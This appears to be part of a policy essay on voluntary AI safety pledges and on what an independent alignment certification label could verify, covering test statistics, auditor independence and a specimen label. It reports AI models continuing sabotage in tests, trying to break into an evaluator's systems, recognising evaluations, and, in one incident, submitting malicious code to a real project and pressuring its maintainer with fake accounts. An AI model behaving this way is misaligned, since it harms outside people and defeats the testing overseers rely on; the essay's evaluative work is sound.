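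Anthropic mainly answers the charge with the argument it made in February, that the world would not be safer if only Anthropic stopped. Six days after the statement, Axios reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI thought their companies' strongest models were too unsafe to release. Anthropic replied that it might slow down or hold models back. Like the new policy, this reply leaves the decision to Anthropic's managers when the time comes.

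The statement appeared while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, when a loss of trust could hurt it most. Such timing can help critics make it more damaging for a company to drop a pledge, but only if investors or customers care.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six technology executives signed a two-page document titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", also known as the White House accord on super intelligence. As reported by Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it says that companies training and deploying the most advanced models should have four layers of control:

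1. Internal controls monitor what the models can do and how well aligned they are, during both training and use. They cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should also keep models from hacking.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same thing.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of them and makes sure that problems get fixed.

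Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Elon Musk was the sixth signatory. The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) and other September reports list him under xAI. Later lists put him under SpaceX, his rocket company, which had bought xAI that February.

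Only five of the 16 companies that signed in 2023 signed the new accord. Microsoft and Amazon did not, although both had signed earlier pledges in Washington in 2023 and in Seoul. All the signatories were American, so the accord included no promises from the Chinese developers of the best openly available models.

The accord has no stated penalty. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies for "tremendous self-policing". Trump also said it was "very hard" for an outsider to get into such complex models, which is roughly what an auditor would have to do under the third layer. Zuckerberg called the accord a start. According to its text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, but the companies committed to them regardless.

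The administration presented this as a deliberate choice. In *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, Robles (2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) sums up the terms for the companies as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

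The accord provides for more internal checking than the 2023 commitments did, but less public disclosure. The companies had not previously promised an auditor or a board committee, and their testing had focused on the period before release. None of the accord's four layers requires a company to publish anything, though only one of the 2023 commitments, public reporting, was itself a promise to publish.

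Wang and colleagues had recommended in 2025 that future commitments be precise, suited to each company's role, and open to public checking. The accord's original text did poorly on all three. It gave no dates and set no standard for a "robust" control. It also gave Nvidia, which mainly sells chips, the same duties as OpenAI.

The White House announced the deadlines two months later, on 3 December, after the companies met the administration's AI task force. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, whose agency was investigating two of the signatories, attended the meeting. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for its technical controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls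 and "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

The dates make the accord more precise, but the pledges remain voluntary. The accord also sets no deadline for auditors to finish, so a company could hire one on December 31 and receive no report for years.

### The Dumfries House Principles

King Charles invited leading figures in AI to Dumfries House in Scotland in September 2026 to consider whether they could all support a set of principles. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that hosts private discussions on world affairs, arranged further confidential talks and published the result on 4 December.

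The Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) lists participants from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon among those who "contributed to the development" of the principles. It does not mention any signing, though some reports said the companies had signed. George Osborne, a former British finance minister who now works for OpenAI, said "we welcome" the principles, which is not a promise to follow them.

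According to the foundation, the principles include "prudence at the frontier" and human accountability. They also state that AI should serve people and the environment and create opportunities in work and education, and that people should share its benefits and burdens fairly. The foundation says it aims to offer values and limits against which people can judge their choices, not to prescribe a regulatory system.

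No company promised to do any of this, so one that ignored it all would not be breaking its word. The foundation deserves some credit for not claiming more. Still, the companies got a reception at Buckingham Palace for their part in the work, and such goodwill is much of what the UN Global Compact offered its members. Sir John Lazar, the president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, said that engineers now had to put the principles into practice by making clear who is accountable at each stage and by testing and monitoring systems. Until that happens, the principles will probably be most useful to employees, who can quote them to their managers as Google's staff once quoted "Don't be evil".

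### Which promises an outsider could find broken

The table sorts the main commitments in the accord, with the dates added in December, and the main themes of the Dumfries House Principles.

| Commitment or principle | Could an outsider find it broken? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Accord: announce a roadmap by 31 December | Yes | Anyone can see whether the company has announced one |
| Accord: hire an outside auditor by 31 December | Yes, if the company names the auditor | The auditor can confirm or deny it |
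| Accord: keep models from hacking other systems | Sometimes, after the damage | A victim may notice the attack |
| Accord: form an internal safety team by 31 December | Hardly | The company can give existing staff a new title |
| Accord: set minimum internal standards by 31 January | No | The company writes them and can keep them private |
| Accord: "aim" to hold a board committee meeting by 31 January | No | A company that holds no meeting can say it aimed to |
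| Accord: have "robust" controls and fix problems | No | Nobody has defined "robust", and the reports go to the company's own board |
| Principles: be prudent at the frontier | No | Every developer already says it is prudent |
| Principles: keep humans accountable | No | The principle does not say which humans, or for what |
| Principles: share benefits and burdens fairly | No | People disagree about what is fair |

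Employees and auditors could tell if a company had broken some of its other pledges. An employee would know if the new safety team had no staff, and an auditor might discover that the company had ignored a problem for months. To find out, everyone else would depend on whistleblowers or on state laws that require companies to report serious incidents.

The promises that are easiest to check also take the least effort to keep. Any of the six companies could write a roadmap and sign a contract with an auditor in a few weeks, so doing both by 31 December would be weak evidence that its models are safe. Missing the date would be more informative, since a company that doesn't keep a promise this easy is unlikely to keep a harder one.

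The promise about hacking matters most to other people, and the companies had reason to know it would be hard to keep, because Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed that their models reached outside systems during tests. The accord's wording may still protect them. It calls for controls to ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", so after another break-in, a company could reply that it had the promised controls, but they failed.

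## What an AI alignment label could verify

The companies that signed the White House accord are due to hire outside auditors by the end of December 2026. An auditor could vouch for an AI system by making one of three claims:

- A process claim is that the developer has a certain procedure and follows it. For example, a senior manager might have to review the safety tests before each release.
- A test claim is that a named version of a model reached a stated result on a stated test.
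- An alignment claim is that the model does what its developers and users intend, including in situations nobody has tested.

An auditor can check a claim about a company's process by reading records and interviewing staff, and a claim about test results by running the test again, but has no comparable way to check a claim that a model is aligned. Proving one of these claims doesn't prove the next, because a company can follow every step of its procedure and still release a bad model, and a model can pass a test and still misbehave in situations the test didn't cover.

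### What existing certificates cover

ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard, supports a claim about how a company manages AI. A certifier checks that the company has put people in charge of AI risks, assesses those risks, audits itself and corrects the problems it finds. The company decides which of its products and offices the certificate covers. The standard sets no maximum error rate, so a company could hold the certificate and sell a model that often fails, as long as it had recorded the risk and decided how to handle it.

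AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, adds claims based on testing. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes a new offering that pairs it with SOC 2, an established examination of a company's security controls. Testers try out the agents directly and repeat the tests every quarter. Quarterly testing is frequent for a certification, but a developer may update an agent several times between tests.

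Fairly Trained, a nonprofit that the composer Ed Newton-Rex founded in 2024, certifies that a developer had permission to use the copyrighted work in a model's training data. The certification covers how the developer made the model, so a buyer can't use it to judge how the model behaves. Fairly Trained relies largely on the developer's written account of its data, so it could easily miss a batch of pirated songs the developer left out.

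ABC, which audits the circulation of British newspapers and magazines, announced a partnership with AAM, its North American counterpart, in October 2026. According to ABC UK's *ABC, AAM partner to advance trust in AI across global media*, their "ethical AI" certification will help media and advertising organizations demonstrate responsible practices. That claim is about the organization's processes, though readers might take "ethical AI" as a judgment on the AI.

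The EU's AI Act requires makers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, to use a CE mark to declare that their products meet the law's requirements. For most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act, the maker assesses its own system. Outside bodies are involved mainly with biometric systems and products such as medical devices. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a comparison of British and EU documents on checking AI, notes that the Act requires testing against predefined metrics and probabilistic thresholds. But the maker has a lot of freedom to choose the thresholds. The general-purpose models behind chatbots are subject to separate rules and have no CE mark of their own.

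| Certificate | What it covers | Who checks | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How a company manages AI risks | A certifier | Process |
| AIUC-1 | A company's controls and the behavior of its AI agents | Outside auditors and testers | Process and test |
| Fairly Trained | Permission to use the training data | The nonprofit, largely from the developer's account | Process |
| ABC and AAM's certificate | AI practices at media and advertising organizations | Industry audit bodies | Process |
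| CE mark | Legal requirements for high-risk systems, including testing | Usually the maker | Process and test |

Published results are the clearest claims about testing. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models in scenarios where they worked as research agents inside an AI company, and measured how often they continued an act of sabotage that was already under way. AISI reports that Claude Mythos Preview did so in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Opus 4.6 in 3%, and Opus 4.7 in none. These results tell a buyer which versions AISI tested and what they did. AISI warns that the tests covered a limited range of bad behavior, so even Opus 4.7's result does not show that the model is aligned.

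Someone also has to check how a model got its score, because models sometimes cheat. In a cyber test that a setup mistake had made impossible to solve, one model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's testing systems. AISI uses an automated monitor to catch such attempts, and treats the monitor's count as a minimum because it may miss some.

### What 3,000 clean tests would show

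Suppose a model goes through 3,000 tests without a single failure. Its true failure rate could still be above zero, because a model that fails once in 10,000 tasks would usually pass all 3,000. If the chance of failure on each test is p and the tests are independent, the chance of a clean run is

(1 − p)^3000

To find the highest failure rate reasonably consistent with a clean run, statisticians usually set this chance at 5% and solve for p:

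p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.0998%

If a model passes all 3,000 tests, testers can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 0.1%, because a model with a rate of 0.1% or more would have less than a 5% chance of passing them all. This limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of tests, so passing 300 tests without a failure gives a limit of 1%, and showing a rate below one in a million takes about 3 million tests.

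A 0.1% limit on the failure rate would be excellent for rude replies but alarming for attacks on other people's computers. An assistant that carries out 10 million tasks a day could make 10,000 such attacks a day without exceeding the limit.

Tests of AI models often aren't independent. If the 3,000 tests are 100 scenarios with 30 rewordings each, and the model handles a scenario the same way under every wording, they amount to only 100 independent tests and the limit is 3%.

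Developers can also repeat a test until they like the result. A model that fails 0.1% of the time has about a 5% chance of a clean run, so a developer that ran the whole set 14 times would have about an even chance of getting at least one. If it published only the clean run, its claim about the test would be true but would not support the statistical conclusion.

The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use. Suppose 2% of customers' tasks are of a kind that the testers left out, and the model fails on 10% of those. Its overall failure rate is then at least 0.2%, twice the supposed limit, even if it passes every other task. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) explains that such gaps are hard to avoid because a commercial AI system usually combines several models with other software and human decisions, and testers cannot fully predict before release how it will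 behave in these settings.

### Models that notice the test

Volkswagen's diesel cars passed emissions tests for years because their software recognized the test and turned on the full pollution controls. Engineers had programmed the cars to do this, but an AI model may learn to recognize a test without anyone intending it.

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the same research, adds that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

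If the model had considered that it might be in a test in 96% of the 3,000 clean tests, only 120 would show how it behaves when it hasn't considered this, and the limit for such cases would be 2.5%. This count is pessimistic, since a model can consider the possibility of a test and still behave as it otherwise would. But testers who don't know how much the suspicion affects behavior can't safely use the other 2,880 tests to predict behavior in real use.

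Anthropic's researchers examine a model's internal activity as well as what it writes, and a second model judges whether awareness of being tested influenced anything the first model did. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), the writer cheema reports that such influence was found in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three other recent Claude models. Cheema complains that Anthropic says little about whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

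Developers can measure, at least roughly, how much a model's behavior depends on its awareness of being tested. In 2025 Anthropic suppressed the internal signs of this awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found that the model misbehaved somewhat more often. An alignment test would be much more useful if developers always reported results with and without this suppression.

A model can also mistake a real environment for a test. In July 2026 AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with access to the real internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people or organizations. In the worst case it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it.

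Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the exercise in a simulation. The model frequently reasoned that its targets were simulated, and gave invalid justifications for this. It also frequently attacked in situations where it told the researchers, when they asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other developers.

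Some researchers recommend that testers treat bad behavior as important evidence of misalignment even if the model wrote that it was in a simulation. Good behavior deserves less weight when the model suspects it is being tested, because it may be behaving well only for the testers. So a failed test can justify withholding an alignment label more easily than a passed test can justify awarding one.

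Newer models did better in the recreated exercise, and XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why. The models may have had better training or been more aware that they were being tested. A label based on their scores would not show which explanation was right.

### A moving target with several owners

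*Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026), which argues for independent certification of AI, points out that even a flawless test before release describes a system only at that moment. A developer can later change a model's behavior with more training, new instructions or access to new tools, and may keep the same product name. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes monitoring systems in use and requiring repeated authorization, which in effect gives each approval an expiry date.

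Testing can also come too late. Developers use their models internally long before they sell them. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that a test of the finished model could not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because the attack arose much earlier in development. Apollo wants outside evaluators to have the same access as employees. It has an interest in this proposal because it is preparing to offer the service, but the timing of the attack supports its argument.

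Deciding whose intentions the model should follow is harder, because the people involved may want different things. A shop that installs a chatbot wants it to recommend the shop's own products, while a customer may want to know if they are cheaper elsewhere. When the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic lift its limits on military use, a model that kept to those limits would have been aligned with its developer but not its user. A model that followed the intentions of both could still harm other people.

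An auditor can avoid the dispute over what "aligned" means by testing a model against a published list of instructions. But the result would show only how well the model followed those instructions in the test, and people who disagree with the list would not accept "aligned" as a fair summary.

Anthropic does not call its models "aligned" in its own most ambitious claim about them. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment" is very unlikely in the models covered. Each adjective narrows the claim. It does not cover misalignment that Anthropic already knows about, which it expects to do little harm, or misalignment that appears only in particular contexts.

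Anthropic supports the claim with four arguments, about earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, the training of the current models, and its alignment tests. Each argument alone supports only a conclusion of "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". If each had a one-in-five chance of missing a badly misaligned model, and their errors were unrelated, all four would miss it only about once in 600 times. If they all failed for the same reason, the chance could be as high as one in five. One possible shared reason, which Anthropic lists among the report's limitations, is that its models may notice tests more often than it believes.

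### Who examines the company

The accord requires an "independent" auditor or evaluator but, as Desai points out, does not define independence or say who is qualified. Two companies could keep the same promise with very different audits. An auditor could approve controls it had helped design, or agree to an audit too narrow to cover the main risks. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI audits and would probably gain business from the stricter rules she proposes, but anyone can read the accord and confirm that it lacks these definitions.

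Desai also observes that the necessary skills are divided between professions. Technical evaluators understand how models behave, while auditors know how to test a company's controls and weigh evidence. Anthropic has hired some of each. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic writes that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it. Accenture is too large to depend on Anthropic, but it has partnered with Anthropic since 2025 to sell services based on Claude, so it benefits if customers trust Claude.

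METR took no payment for its work at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR has similar arrangements with other AI companies. Unpaid evaluators still face some pressure, because they need access to do their work and a company can choose not to invite them back. In the Gujarat experiment, auditors became more truthful after researchers stopped factories from choosing and paying them, but AI companies still choose their evaluators.

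METR's four reviews of Anthropic in 2026 show how much a review's results depend on the reviewer's access. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR agreed with the conclusion, partly because of later evidence, but found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support it. In one error, Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no".

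Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could veto or redact the review, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. This is reassuring about Anthropic's conduct in that case, but a reader who saw only approving reviews from an evaluator working on such terms would not know whether the company had vetoed others.

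Anthropic then gave METR much greater access to study how far AI was speeding up the company's research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that from 12 August to 29 October METR could see test scores for unreleased models and question Anthropic's researchers. Anthropic could decline individual requests, and METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself. METR alone controlled its methods and conclusions.

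Anthropic wrote in its public August report that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Access to the private version revealed that Anthropic's best estimate was just below 2 and that it thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. One of its indicators implied 1.97. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought that Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

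Readers had to take much of this on trust. Anthropic could remove anything confidential, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could at least report that it had seen this evidence and how much its conclusions depended on it. Anthropic said the details could help other developers go faster. That may well be its real reason, and a good one, but only Anthropic and METR can tell whether a particular redaction protects the public, the company's lead or its reputation.

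As a compromise, a second evaluator, chosen by someone other than the company, could read the full evidence and report whether it supports the first evaluator's conclusions. The public would still have to trust someone, but it would no longer depend on a single team whose access the company controls.

### Levels of assurance

A label could also show how thorough the checking was. *Frontier AI Auditing*, which proposes outside audits of leading AI companies, defines four "AI Assurance Levels". They range from a time-limited audit of particular systems to continuous verification designed to withstand deception. The proposal treats the first level as a baseline for advanced developers generally and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

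This would help buyers distinguish a two-week review from months of work with full access. It would also let auditors start with what they can do now, without claiming that it is enough for every risk. But people may think a higher level means a safer model. A dangerous model could receive a high level because an auditor had investigated it thoroughly and documented the danger well.

### A specimen label

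The label below combines these safeguards. The developer, model and auditor are invented. The last column shows whether today's methods could support each line.

| Line | Wording | Could today's methods support it? |
|---|---|---|
| Exact claim | In 3,000 simulated office tasks, the model never used a password or file that it had not been given. | Yes. Another tester can check the records and repeat the tasks. |
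| Model version | Larkmoor AI's Heron 2.3, build 412, with its standard instructions and its email and calendar tools. Tested 1–12 March 2027. | Yes, for the auditor. Customers cannot easily confirm that this version is answering them. |
| Evidence | The register holds every transcript. If the tasks are independent and a fair sample of office use, the failure rate is below 0.1% with 95% confidence. | Partly. The calculation is sound, but it is hard to show that the sample is fair. |
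| Awareness of testing | The auditor found signs that the model suspected a test in 1,260 tasks. For the other 1,740, the limit is 0.17%. | Partly. A model may suspect a test without leaving signs that anyone can detect. |
| Auditor | Tansley Assurance, which the register chose at random from its approved list. It had the same access as an employee and did not need Larkmoor's permission to publish. | Yes, but AI companies do not currently accept these terms. |
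| Payer | A common fund that all labeled developers pay into. The auditor's fee is fixed. | Yes, but someone would have to set up the fund. |
| Exclusions | Other tools, customized versions, deliberate misuse and tasks longer than a day. The auditor did not assess whether the model is aligned. | Yes. |
| Expiry date | 30 June 2027, or the first change to the model, its instructions or its tools. | Yes, if the developer reports every change. |
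| Penalty | Larkmoor owes $20 million if it gave false information or hid a change. The auditor is liable for damage if it did not take reasonable care. | Yes, through a contract or a new law. |
| Public register | Entry 17 lists every attempt at this test, including failed and abandoned ones, and all complaints. | Yes, if developers must register each attempt before it starts. |

Most lines on the label need better rules more than better science. The main scientific gaps are in the lines on evidence and awareness of testing. If the first line were "Heron 2.3 is aligned", nobody could fill in the evidence line, because no known set of tests would be enough to support that claim.

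The penalty may also be too small. With a 10% chance of detection, the $20 million penalty would deter Larkmoor from making a false statement only if the label was worth less than $2 million to it. A single contract could be worth more than that to a large developer.

Buyers would probably still read too much into the label. Larkmoor would shorten the ten lines to "independently tested" in its advertisements, and few people would look up the exclusions. In surveys, certification labels have increased people's stated trust in AI systems in general, so a narrow finding about passwords could easily make customers less careful about the model's medical advice.

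Careful findings can also lose their qualifications without a label. METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast applied only to well-specified tasks, and *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that it ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis. AP (2026) opened its report with the simpler statement that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

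Computer security offers a closer precedent. Evaluators certify products at levels from 1 to 7 under an international scheme called the Common Criteria. Microsoft's Windows 2000 reached level 4 in 2002, and the next year the Blaster worm infected large numbers of computers running it. The certificate was not wrong, but as the computer scientist Jonathan Shapiro explained in "Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation" (2003), the evaluation's requirements assumed that users were not hostile, so the certificate was a poor guide for any computer connected to the internet.

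A professional buyer, such as a hospital or an insurer, might still find the specimen label useful, because it can pay someone to read all ten lines, ask about the exclusions and refuse a model whose label has expired. For consumers, publishing the register without a badge might be better, since a badge would be too small to list the limits of the approval.
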